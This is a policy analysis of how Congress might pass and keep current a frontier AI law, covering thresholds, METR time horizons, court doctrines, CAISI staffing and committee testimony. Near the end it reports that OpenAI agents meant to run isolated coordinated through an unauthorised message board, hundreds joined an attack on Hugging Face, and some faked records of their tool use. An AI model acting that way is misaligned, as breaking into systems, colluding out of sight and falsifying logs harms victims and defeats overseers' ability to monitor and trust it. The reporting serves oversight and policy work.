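### The missed deadline for Section 702

A deadline does not always force Congress to act, though supporters of AI rules sometimes hope that one will. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad with the help of American companies, and this collection also picks up messages from Americans. The government says that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702, but Congress let it expire on 12 June 2026.

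Members of both parties wanted a warrant requirement for searches of Americans' data, and because of the dispute Congress had already resorted to a series of short extensions. In April the House voted 235 to 191 for a bill that would have renewed FISA Section 702 until 2029 and banned a central bank digital currency. The Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking it up. On 11 June the House rejected another extension by 218 votes to 198, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *FISA Section 702 Lapsed on Friday* (2026).

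Accounts of the final collapse emphasize different causes. Grayer, Kim and DeChalus (2026) report in *FISA* that Democrats withdrew after Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official with no demonstrated national security experience, as acting director of national intelligence. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, told them that the parties had been close to an extension until then. Techdirt's *FISA 702 Surveillance Authority Expires* (2026) blames Trump for tying renewal to a voting bill that he could not pass. Both decisions may have contributed, and each made a deal harder to reach.

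Members could also miss the June deadline without an immediate loss of intelligence. KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026) explains that the law allows collection to continue until the court's annual approval runs out, which happens on 17 March 2027.

The same could happen to a frontier AI law with an expiry date, like the one in the June draft of the Great American AI Act. If the safety duties lapsed, nothing would visibly go wrong right away, and any president or faction that wanted a concession could hold up the renewal.

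### Could duties on frontier developers pass the same way?

Trump signed every measure that became law, so none of them shows that Congress can regulate AI against his wishes. The laws also gave their tasks mostly to agencies that already did related work, such as the FTC, which polices platforms, and the energy commission, which sets transmission rules. The chip bills fit this pattern, since the Commerce Department already licenses exports. Export control is also an easier subject for Congress because it is a federal responsibility, and members can tighten it without first deciding what happens to state AI laws.

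The FRONTIER Act is much harder to pass because it would create a new rule-writing office and because of the dispute over state law. Attaching it to a defence bill would avoid a separate floor vote in each chamber but would not remove either problem. The chairs of the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee would still expect to approve the text, as Scott did for the chip bills, and could block it.

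Rules for companies that sell to the Pentagon would fit a defence bill better, because the Armed Services committees control that subject. The House version of the fiscal 2027 bill would set up a programme to track AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Defense Department. A separate bipartisan Senate bill would create reporting requirements for large AI contractors, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026). Such requirements could quickly apply to several frontier developers, but only to those that want defence contracts. They would probably not cover an unreleased model like the one in the Hugging Face attack, since the department would not be using it.

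Of the measures in the FRONTIER Act, a general duty to report serious incidents has the best chance of passing as part of a defence bill. CAISI could receive the reports, so Congress would not need to create a new office at first, and the duty could leave state reporting laws in place. But companies would then get nothing in return, and no group of businesses would lobby for the duty as gas, wind and solar developers did for the permitting law.

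The realistic way for Congress to pass AI measures is to include them in the annual defence bill, the NDAA, for fiscal 2028, which it will write in 2027. Adam Smith and Jack Reed, both Democrats, are in line to chair the two Armed Services committees, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). A defence bill might survive Trump's opposition. He vetoed the one for fiscal 2021, and Congress overrode him by 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. That law included the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which required NIST to develop a voluntary framework for managing AI risks.

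The precedent is encouraging but limited. Trump's complaints in 2020 were mainly about social media companies and the names of military bases, he had just lost an election, and Republicans wanted the defence bill more than they wanted to please him. In 2027 he would have the simpler option of asking Republican negotiators to remove the AI section before the bill reached him, a tactic that worked against the GAIN AI Act. Democrats would run the negotiations, but they would still need Republican votes to pass the final text in the Senate.

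### Scrutiny of rules in must-pass bills

Attaching complex rules to a defence bill makes it harder for members to examine the rules or reject them separately. Civil liberties groups are making this argument about Section 702, which some members want to renew through this year's NDAA. Senator Mark Warner says attaching it to a larger bill is the only way to renew it before January. More than two dozen groups, including the ACLU and the Brennan Center, asked leaders to keep it out of the NDAA and other must-pass bills, according to Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew*. If leaders included it in the NDAA anyway, a member who wanted a warrant requirement would have to vote against the whole defence bill to show that.

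Technical rules carry an additional risk because small changes in wording can have large effects. Negotiators privately softened the MATCH Act's limits on servicing equipment, and outsiders know this only because unnamed people told a reporter. Published accounts still disagree on whether the AI OVERWATCH ban is permanent, and a chipmaker can't check until the text appears, possibly only days before the vote.

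Supporters of attachment can reply that the scrutiny happens earlier. AI OVERWATCH had a committee vote in January and was public for most of a year, and the chairs who cleared it have staff who know export controls. A separate floor debate might have added little, and the likely alternative was no law. Where a statute leaves the details to an agency, public comment on the proposed rule provides another check.

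That is a fair defence of the chip bills, but it would be a poor one for the FRONTIER Act in its present form, because the Act has had no markup and still contains faulty cross-references. Its emergency power to suspend a model could take effect before any agency had written a rule, so public comment would come too late to fix the wording. If Trahan and her colleagues want to pass the Act as part of the fiscal 2028 defence bill, a committee should first amend and approve the text, preferably by the summer of 2027, while members can still change it.

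## Writing technical rules that stay current

A committee that marks up the FRONTIER Act in 2027 will have to decide which technical details to write into the statute and which to leave to an agency. Companies can rely on a number in the statute, and no official can quietly relax it, but only Congress can update it. An agency can update a number it set itself much more easily, though a company may challenge the new one in court.

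The Stored Communications Act of 1986 shows how a fixed number in a law can become badly outdated. The government needed a warrant to read an email that a provider had stored for 180 days or less, but could get older messages with a subpoena. This made some sense when storage was expensive and few people left old mail on a server. In 2016 the House voted 419 to 0 to require a warrant for email of any age, but the Senate did not pass the bill.

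### Four ways to define a frontier model

President Biden's 2023 order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations of training compute. The same number is now in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act. Drafters like compute thresholds because a company can calculate its compute before training starts, and nobody has to judge what the model will be able to do.

A compute threshold misses dangerous models that can be trained with little compute. Suppose the compute needed to reach a given level of ability halves each year. An ability that takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would then take 5 × 10²⁵ in 2028, and a company could build a model with that ability without becoming a frontier developer. A company might also stay below the threshold through distillation, which means training a small model on the answers of a large one. The House text counts the original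 training run and later fine-tuning, but it is unclear whether the large model's compute would count too.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the under secretary of commerce for AI security would review the compute and revenue thresholds at least every two years. The under secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them, even though the bill requires the reviews to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are the best reason for lowering the compute threshold. In California, only the legislature can change the compute threshold, with yearly advice from the state's Department of Technology.

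Revenue is easier to verify, because companies already keep accounts, and a revenue threshold spares universities and small start-ups. But it misses a well-funded laboratory that has nothing to sell yet, and companies can arrange their ownership to stay below it. To prevent this, the FRONTIER Act counts the revenue of affiliates, but its definition of an affiliate mentions only control "through an intermediary". Read literally, that definition excludes a parent company that owns its AI laboratory directly. A court might well reject that reading, but the committee could remove the doubt by adding "directly or".

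A definition based on measured capability tracks the actual danger most closely. If a model can break into computer networks unaided, it is covered no matter what it cost or who built it. But the developer can't be sure the law applies until the model exists, and the result depends on how the model is tested. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, describes its process in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It first tries different tools and settings on a small set of tasks. It then runs the model six times on each task in a larger set, and reviewers check whether the model succeeded by cheating. This takes at least one to two weeks. A developer that tested its own model with poorer tools could get a lower score and escape the rule without falsifying anything.

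Capability tests also become less useful over time, because models can learn the answers to public questions during training. Scale AI, which wrote a chemistry test with CAISI, therefore withholds the test data from developers. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the test has 600 questions on chemistry with both harmless and harmful uses. The roughly 30 frontier models Scale tested were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached roughly 67%. These scores don't show where a legal threshold should be, so someone who understands chemical weapons has to set it and reset it when the test changes. Congress can therefore hardly use a capability definition without delegating that choice.

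Executive Order 14409 uses a classified benchmark of cyber capability, whose threshold the director of the National Security Agency can change. Secrecy makes it harder for developers to train a model to the test. The benchmark would miss a model that was dangerous only in biology. A developer can also avoid the benchmark by not submitting a model. The think tank IAPS noted that the order does not specify which factors will determine the threshold or how much the government will publish.

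A secret threshold is tolerable in a voluntary programme but would be much harder to defend in a law with penalties of $1 million a day, because courts expect the government to give fair notice of what it punishes. Congress could deal with this by having the agency tell each developer privately that its model is covered, and by starting the developer's duties on that date.

The best definition would probably combine compute and capability. Any model above a fairly low compute threshold would have to be tested with a government-approved test, and only models that scored high would need audits and continuing assessment. A compute threshold that was too low would make a company lose a few weeks to testing, but one that was too high could let a dangerous model go untested, so the agency would need the power to lower it.

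### What can change in 24 months

If a member reintroduced the FRONTIER Act in January 2027 and Congress took a year to pass it, large developers would not have to publish a safety framework until January 2029, two years after the text was written.

METR's time horizon gives a rough idea of how far models could advance in that time. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that a model is expected to complete half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. In January, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 131 days (about 4.3 months) using models released since 2023, and 89 days for the period since 2024. A doubling time of four months lies between these two estimates.

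If the doubling time is *d* months, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(24/*d*) in 24 months. A doubling time of four months gives six doublings, or a factor of 64, and a doubling time of seven months gives a factor of about 11.

| Doubling time | Growth in 6 months | Growth in 12 months | Growth in 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.8-fold | 3.3-fold | 11-fold |
| 4.3 months | 2.6-fold | 6.9-fold | 48-fold |
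| 4 months | 2.8-fold | 8-fold | 64-fold |

Suppose a committee wrote its safety rules for models that could do one-hour tasks. By the time the rules applied, the best models could do 11-hour tasks on the slower trend and 64-hour tasks on the faster one. A rule that assumed a person would check the model's work every hour would be out of date in either case.

These figures are much less certain than the arithmetic makes them look. In May, when METR published a result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take a person eight hours or longer, so few are long enough to test the strongest models. A horizon of 64 hours is far outside the range that METR can measure reliably. METR also tests mainly software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a model's danger does not rise in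 proportion to its horizon.

A time horizon would also make a poor legal threshold because the measurements are so uncertain. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) gave typical error bars of about a factor of two in each direction, and found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. If a law applied at eight hours, a model measured at eight might really be at four or 16. METR (2026) reports that correcting a modelling mistake this year lowered the results for recent models by up to 20%. Under such a law, a correction of that size could have suddenly released a company from its duties.

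### The supercomputer threshold of 1997

Congress has used a computing threshold before. The defence bill for fiscal 1998 required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling a computer faster than 2,000 million theoretical operations per second to any of about 50 countries, including China and Russia. The president could raise the threshold, but an increase could not take effect until 180 days after he reported it to Congress.

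The original threshold was out of date almost immediately. In 1999 Apple advertised a desktop computer, the Power Mac G4, as so powerful that the government classed it as a weapon. President Clinton announced a higher threshold that July, but it didn't take effect until January 2000. Congress later cut the waiting period for such changes to 60 days. By early 2002 the threshold had reached 190,000, 95 times the original.

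Without the power to update the threshold, the law would have made exporters file notices for ordinary office computers. But no threshold for a single computer, however often it was updated, could stop buyers from linking many slower machines together to get the performance that the law was meant to control.

Both problems could return with the FRONTIER Act. Distillation may make training compute a poor measure, as clusters did with the speed of a single machine, so the agency should be able to replace the measure as well as the number. The bill also delays every threshold increase until at least 180 days after the final rule. Nobody needs six months to prepare for a higher threshold, because it only frees companies from duties. The delay would make more sense for lowering a threshold, but the bill does not allow that.

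### What the courts require of a delegation

Until 2024, courts usually accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended this practice, known as *Chevron* deference, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. They still respect Congress's choice to delegate authority to an agency, by letting it define a term or by using a flexible word such as "appropriate". In those cases, the court checks that the agency stayed within its limits and gave good reasons.

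This makes the exact wording of an AI law more important. If the under secretary issued a rule that counted a model's escape from a test environment as a "loss of control", which the FRONTIER Act leaves undefined, a developer could argue in court that this was not the best reading of the term. If the bill instead said "loss of control, as the under secretary defines it by regulation", the developer would have to show that the definition was unreasonable or outside the statute.

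Companies can also challenge a rule years after an agency issues it. Under *Corner Post v. Board of Governors*, also decided in 2024, the six-year limit for suing over a federal rule starts when the rule first injures the company that sues. A start-up founded in 2035 could therefore contest a rule from 2028.

The major questions doctrine, a separate obstacle, requires agencies to have clear authority from Congress before they decide matters of great economic and political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court refused to let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) use an old clause of the Clean Air Act to move power generation away from coal. The doctrine seriously threatens any agency that tries to regulate frontier models under a statute on another subject. It threatens the FRONTIER Act much less, because the bill expressly lets the commerce secretary suspend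 a model. A later secretary who used the same clause to limit the construction of data centres would face a serious challenge under the doctrine.

Congress also has to give an agency some guidance. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court ruled six to three against opponents of a federal telephone subsidy, who argued that Congress had not properly limited the FCC's power to decide how much to collect from phone companies. The Court found the limits sufficient because the statute set out a general policy and the boundaries of the agency's power. The FRONTIER Act would probably pass this test, because it requires the under secretary to set thresholds that cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and exclude the rest.

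### An AI agency after *Trump v. Slaughter*

Congress used to protect some regulators from political pressure by letting the president remove their members only for causes such as neglect of duty. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down that protection for members of the FTC by six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Supreme Court majority held that an agency exercises executive power when it issues binding rules, decides cases or sues private parties, and that the president must be able to remove the people who do this. A frontier AI commission would need at least some of these powers, so the president could probably remove its members at will, even if the statute gave them fixed terms. On the same day, the Court upheld removal protection for Federal Reserve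 governors because of the Fed's distinct history, which a new AI agency would not share.

The FRONTIER Act would not create an independent agency, because the commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary and could normally dismiss that official too. The Court left open whether a president can directly remove an official appointed by a department head, but a president who can dismiss the secretary will seldom need that power.

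Congress still has some ways to limit political control. The Congressional Research Service mentions Senate confirmation, quorum requirements, and voting rules that require support from the minority party. These would make it harder for one party to misuse an AI commission, but they would also slow the commission down, and without a quorum it could not act at all. For emergency orders against a dangerous model, the risk of delay or inaction outweighs the protection. That risk is more acceptable for changes to thresholds, which are rarely needed within days.

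The ruling also gives members of Congress a reason to hesitate before delegating. Justice Neil Gorsuch observed that Congress may need a veto-proof majority to take power back from an agency, since a president is unlikely to sign a bill that reduces his own authority. If Democrats gave the Trump administration the power to suspend models, they could not count on taking it back in 2028.

### Broad duties and outside auditors

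Congress can keep a rule current by putting a broad duty in the statute and letting an agency write the standards. Workplace safety law has worked like this since 1970. Employers must keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious harm, even if no government standard covers the particular hazard. A similar duty on frontier developers would cover a new danger before the agency had written a standard for it.

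Nobody has agreed on many of the standards for AI. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies the evaluation of AI agents, said in AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* that older tests look only at the final result, such as whether an agent booked the right flight. Testers have to examine every step to learn whether the agent made a serious mistake along the way. Until an agency can describe a good test of this kind, companies will have to guess what the broad duty requires, and some will interpret it in their own favour.

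Outside auditors can change their methods from one model to the next without waiting for a new rule. The FRONTIER Act makes good use of this by requiring any organisation that wants a licence to assess the largest developers to explain how its methods will keep pace with the technology. The under secretary must revoke the licence if those methods become obsolete. An assessor who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the commerce secretary within 72 hours, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. AP points out that companies can currently give outside evaluators limited access or stop using them.

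Independence is harder to secure than access. The bill's top tier has few developers, so an assessor that lost one client might lose much of its income. The bill requires the Government Accountability Office to report on the problem every year, but it would be better to have the under secretary assign assessors to developers. Developers would still pay their assessors but couldn't choose lenient ones.

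Using private assessors should be lawful if officials keep the final decision. In the telephone case, the FCC relied on a private company to work out the figures behind its charges, and the Court accepted this because the company was subordinate to the commission. An assessor under the FRONTIER Act reports and recommends, and only the government can suspend a model or seek a penalty.

### Expiry dates and faster rules

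Expiry dates are a weak way to keep technical details up to date. The safety provisions in the June draft would last three years. In that time, the task length METR measures would grow about 35-fold if it doubled every seven months, and 512-fold if it doubled every four. A review at that point would come too late, and Congress might miss the date anyway, as it did with Section 702.

An expiry date makes more sense for emergency powers, especially after *Slaughter*. If the power to suspend models expired after three years, Congress could let it lapse without having to override a veto. Congress could leave the reporting and framework duties permanent.

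Thresholds need regular review, but ordering an agency to do it is not enough. Since the late 1970s, the Clean Air Act has required EPA to review its air quality standards every five years. EPA set a limit for lead in 1978 and did not tighten it until 2008, when it cut the limit to one-tenth of the old level after an environmental group sued and a court ordered a review.

A default is more effective, as Congress showed in a 1984 law on hazardous waste. The law would ban the disposal of untreated waste on land if EPA missed its deadlines for setting treatment standards. Industry wanted the standards because it would otherwise face the ban, and EPA finished the last set in May 1990, the month it was due. An AI law could automatically halve the compute threshold whenever the under secretary missed a two-year review. Developers would then have their own reason to demand the review.

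Expedited rulemaking is the most useful of these remedies for test methods and reporting formats. The FRONTIER Act requires notice and public comment for every regulation. Its 180-day deadlines are optimistic for a new office, since major federal rules commonly take more than a year. Congress could instead authorise interim rules that take effect immediately and expire after, say, 12 months unless the agency has considered comments and issued a final version. Agencies can already skip advance comment for good cause, but courts interpret that exception narrowly, so the statute should grant the power expressly.

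Interim rules would be riskier for thresholds and anything that carries a large penalty. If an agency got one of these rules wrong, a company might have to stop work on a model before its engineers could explain the error.

### Whether CAISI could do the work

All of this requires people in government who understand frontier models. The obvious place to find them is CAISI, which the administration recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In July, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* described its technical staff as among the strongest in Washington. The staff includes Paul Christiano, who formerly led alignment work at OpenAI.

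CAISI has too few technical employees. According to IFP, a think tank, CAISI had about $15 million in fiscal 2026, including part of a temporary loan from a government technology fund. IFP estimates that one technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overhead, so $15 million would pay for about 43 people if CAISI spent nothing on computing or contractors. IFP thinks CAISI needs $26 million a year for basic evaluations and standards, and $84 million for everything the administration asked of it in the 2025 AI Action Plan. Neither figure includes the cost of licensing assessors or enforcing a statute.

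Britain's AI Security Institute has more than three times as many staff as CAISI and almost six times the funding, according to Transformer. AP puts the funding at eight times CAISI's, probably because it counts only CAISI's regular $10 million appropriation and leaves out the loan.

More money is possible but uncertain. The White House requested $27 million for fiscal 2027, just above IFP's lower estimate. A separate House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would put CAISI's role into law and authorise $20 million. In committee, Obernolte proposed raising that to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment. The trade publication FedScoop reports that he withdrew it because nobody could yet say what CAISI would need, while Transformer cites a House rule that capped the amount.

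CAISI also has no authority over developers or other federal agencies. It tests models under voluntary agreements, and no one has to act on its findings. Transformer reports that CAISI tested an Anthropic model days before the Commerce Department restricted it in June, but that the results seem to have had little influence on the decision. That month, the administration also stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments.

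CAISI's leadership is also unsettled. The administration removed one director in April after four days, and his successor resigned within months. AP found that by November the head of NIST was also running CAISI, and that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* described a plan in October to transfer three senior officials there. Being closer to the president might give CAISI more influence and money. But it would also help political staff suppress an unwelcome result, a serious weakness in a body that may have to tell a commerce secretary that a popular model is dangerous.

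CAISI could give useful technical advice on a frontier AI law today, but it could not administer one. The under secretary who would administer the FRONTIER Act would need many of the same specialists. If Congress expects to pass a law in 2027, it should increase CAISI's budget first. 180 days may not be long enough to recruit an engineer and obtain a security clearance, let alone write the rules.

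## What expert testimony can and cannot give committees

Members of Congress who write a frontier AI law will need technical advice long before any agency has to administer it, and some of that advice will come from witnesses at committee hearings. Hearings are useful for putting facts and promises on the public record, but they are a poor way to find out what a company's model can do. Witnesses also rarely supply wording that a committee can put straight into a bill.

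### How a hearing works

The committee's chair decides who testifies. Staff look for suitable witnesses, and other members of the majority can suggest names. In *How Are Politicians Informed?*, Ban, Park and You explain that since 1970 the minority has had the right to call its own witnesses on at least one day of each hearing. In practice, the two parties usually agree beforehand how many witnesses each gets on the panel.

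Witnesses send in a written statement and then summarise it aloud, usually in five minutes. Members then take turns asking questions, usually for five minutes each. A committee of 24 members can question a witness for two hours, but each member has only five minutes to press an evasive witness. Members can send further questions in writing, and the answers go into the printed record.

House rules allow a better format for technical subjects. A committee can give each party up to half an hour with a single witness and let its staff ask the questions. An engineer on the staff could then follow up on a vague answer about how a company tests its models, which most members could not do.

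The House requires witnesses from outside government to disclose federal grants and contracts, and payments from foreign governments, that relate to the subject of the hearing. They must also say whether they are directors, officers or advisers of an organisation with an interest in that subject. The rule does not expressly cover research grants from companies, so a professor whose laboratory receives money from an AI developer could testify on a bill without mentioning the funding. The Senate has no equivalent rule that applies to all its committees.

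Committees can put witnesses under oath, but in many hearings they don't. Lying under oath is perjury, and knowingly making a false statement to a committee's investigation can be a crime even without an oath. Falsely claiming not to remember is much harder to prosecute.

A committee can subpoena a witness who refuses to come. If the witness still refuses, the House or Senate can vote to hold them in contempt and refer the case to the Justice Department, which will answer to President Trump throughout the next Congress. The Senate can also ask a federal court to order a private company to comply, but the case may take months.

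### Closed briefings and the AI Insight Forums

Members also meet experts in private. The table compares hearings, closed briefings and the AI Insight Forums that Chuck Schumer organised in 2023 as Senate majority leader.

| | Public hearing | Closed briefing | AI Insight Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the speakers | The chair, with some minority witnesses | Whoever organises it | Schumer and three other senators |
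| Oath | If the committee wants one | No | No |
| Power to compel attendance | Yes | No | No |
| Public record | Transcript and written statements | Usually none | Written statements |

Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* reports nine forums and three briefings for all senators in the 2023–24 Congress. At the first forum, senators heard from the heads of the largest technology companies and some of their critics, and could ask questions only in writing. Schumer and three colleagues published a policy roadmap in May 2024. It recommended spending at least $32 billion a year on non-defence AI research and left most of the lawmaking to committees, which did not produce a general AI law. Raw Story adds that many of the advances senators heard about are now obsolete.

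Private meetings let experts describe a security flaw without publicising it, and let senators ask basic questions without looking foolish on television, but outsiders can't check what the speakers said. In December 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee behind closed doors while Congress was considering limits on chip sales to China. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025), most of the senators would not discuss the conversation afterwards, and the excluded Democrats called for him to testify in public. The Democrats had to wait a year for that testimony.

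### Who testifies, and what members learn

Ban and colleagues collected records of 74,082 committee hearings held between 1960 and 2018 and sorted the more than 755,000 witnesses into 18 types by employer. Federal officials were the largest group, at 25%. Companies and trade associations together made up 15%, and think tanks and universities 8%. The number of witnesses appearing before committees has fallen by roughly four-fifths since its peak in the late 1970s.

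To compare what different witnesses offer, the researchers counted words associated with analysis in House transcripts from 1997 to 2016. Among the witnesses, federal officials and researchers used the highest proportion of these words, and private citizens and religious representatives used the lowest. The gap between officials and citizens was only about 32 words in an average testimony of 1,923. The count measures how witnesses talk, so someone who misled a committee in analytical language would also score well.

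Committees invite relatively more officials, researchers and companies to hearings that aren't about a particular bill. Once a committee is considering a bill, it turns to unions, trade associations and membership groups, whose reactions help members judge whether the bill can pass. A committee that wants to learn how developers test frontier models should therefore do so before its hearing on the text of the FRONTIER Act.

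The mix of witnesses also changes when the president's party does not control the House. Federal officials' share of witnesses at hearings on legislation falls by 2.6 percentage points, while the share from think tanks and universities, which averages 9.3%, rises by two points. The drop in officials occurs mainly on subjects the president emphasises in State of the Union speeches.

The staff of CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, have examined frontier models under agreements with developers, and most academics have not. In 2027, a Democratic committee chair who distrusts the administration may still prefer to hear from academics. If CAISI staff do testify, the White House may want to approve what they say.

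### The parties' different reading lists

The work of researchers who testify may still appeal mainly to one party. *Northwestern study finds science used differently by policymakers in different parties* (Northwestern University, 2025) describes a study led by Dashun Wang and Alexander Furnas that found systematic differences in how much science each party cites and on what subjects. In committees, Democrats cited research at almost twice the rate of Republicans, and among think tanks the ratio was five to one, according to Ruiz-Branch in *Policy decisions affected by party affiliation, views about science*. The House Energy and Commerce Committee, which now has the FRONTIER Act before it, cited research on gun violence and youth e-cigarette use under Democrats, and on opioids and air pollution under Republicans, according to Digital Journal.

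A second study, *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential* (Furnas and Wang, 2026), measured how much research the parties share, using committee documents and the publications of 121 think tanks. These contained about 425,000 citations to nearly 200,000 papers, and both parties cited only 6.7% of the papers, according to Kellogg Insight's *Divided in Politics, United in Science*. That figure probably overstates the divide, because the average paper had only about two citations and a paper cited once cannot have been cited by both parties.

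Much of the research also reaches government second-hand. *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States* (2026) found that governments cited think tanks more than any other source of science-based policy information in 13 of 17 policy areas. Some think tanks are neutral, but others choose evidence to support a position.

In *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2004), the political scientist Kevin Esterling argues that interest groups can make Congress better informed, because they encourage it to adopt policies that are likely to succeed and avoid those with a high risk of failure. That requires good evidence about which policies succeed. Few studies yet show which safeguards make frontier models safer, so a company and its critics can each find a qualified witness to support its position.

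Members of both parties already use some of the same evidence about AI. In September, seven Democrats and three Republicans asked House leaders to advance AI safeguards. According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards*, their letter relied on a review by two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, of the attack on Hugging Face.

### Huang's three hours under oath

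On 3 December the Senate Banking Committee questioned Nvidia's Jensen Huang about how the company's chips reached China. He acknowledged that smugglers had taken some there, according to the Associated Press' *Jensen Huang Faced Bruising Questions Over Affairs, Chip Smuggling* (2026). In a Bloomberg interview in November 2025, he had said the company found "no diversion". Senator Elizabeth Warren read his words back to him, reminded him that he was under oath and asked whether his earlier statements were true, but he would not answer yes or no (Engadget, *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*). Anyone can now compare the two accounts, which may be more useful to an investigator or a shareholder's lawyer than to the senators.

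The hearing was the third session on the subject that week. Two House committees had questioned Huang in private on Tuesday and Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, on Wednesday. Members said afterwards that Teter had contradicted Huang, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). Teter told them that a former executive of Megaspeed, a customer under investigation for smuggling, had asked Huang for a job. Representative Gregory Meeks said that Huang had not mentioned this the day before. Huang's most frequent answers to members were that he didn't recall or didn't know.

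Questioning people separately is a good way to find contradictions, but resolving them usually requires documents. Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, told Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, that he would demand that the company preserve all its records on the matter (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Scott was also willing to subpoena the board.

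Huang, too, lacked some facts. He said Nvidia had no proof that Megaspeed had smuggled its chips, partly because Megaspeed had blocked some of Nvidia's inspections. The senators could not have learned where those chips were by questioning him.

The testimony can't have persuaded Scott to support new export limits, because Eastland reports that he had approved adding the three chip bills to the defence bill shortly before he opened the hearing. The prospect of the hearing may have had more effect. Three days before it, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States would have to install software that can track the location of its chips. Nvidia could later drop that requirement, but it could not drop a legal duty under the Chip Security Act.

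### What a company says about its own models

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave the best-known testimony on frontier AI in May 2023. He told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models and be able to withdraw a licence. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of OpenAI, also wanted an agency. The third witness, Christina Montgomery of IBM, preferred rules for particular uses of AI. Because Altman and Marcus had different interests, their agreement was better evidence for an agency than the testimony of either alone.

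Two years later, Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". By September 2026 he was supporting slower development of frontier AI, MeriTalk reports. He may have had good reasons each time, since the models and the politics had both changed. But Congress had not written his 2023 proposal into law, so OpenAI was free to abandon it. Members can learn from such testimony what a company will accept at the moment, but they have to act quickly to hold the company to it.

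Honest testimony can still be wrong about what a model has done. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and the company did not know for about a week, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. If Altman had testified under oath the day after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, he could truthfully have said he knew of no such attack by OpenAI's models.

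METR and Redwood learned much more by examining the agents' records. Roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. In about 7% of the transcripts the reviewers evaluated, agents had successfully faked records of the tools they used, though only on a small scale. A company's executives could easily miss this, and a committee that relied on them would miss it too.

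In a September letter, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations told senators that lawmakers had no "meaningful insight" into what the models could do (ARI, 2026). This slightly overstates the problem, since the METR and Redwood review was already public. But OpenAI had given the reviewers access, and another company could refuse. The letter asked for mandatory independent audits. Until Congress requires them, a committee could subpoena a developer's test records, but it would need staff who can understand them.

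Democrats have said they will investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents, according to Lau and colleagues. They would learn more by requesting the records before holding the hearing.

### Hinton's warning and the dispute over dates

On 16 September, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for work on neural networks, briefed members of Congress at the invitation of Senator Bernie Sanders. Sanders had also invited the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026). Because this was a briefing, there was no official record or sworn testimony, as HuffPost Greece's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026) points out, and the public knows only what the participants told reporters.

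Geoffrey Hinton said Congress had "maybe a year, but not much more than a year" to set up safeguards (NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026)). He said AI was already designing better AI and would get out of control unless developers slowed down.

Sanders had invited both parties to the briefing, but John Kennedy of Louisiana was the only Republican who came, according to SBS's *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실"* (2026), a Korean report based on NBC News. Kennedy needed little persuading. He separately asked the Senate for unanimous consent to pass a bill on shutting down AI agents. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican who had not been at the briefing, objected, and a single objection is enough to block a bill under that procedure.

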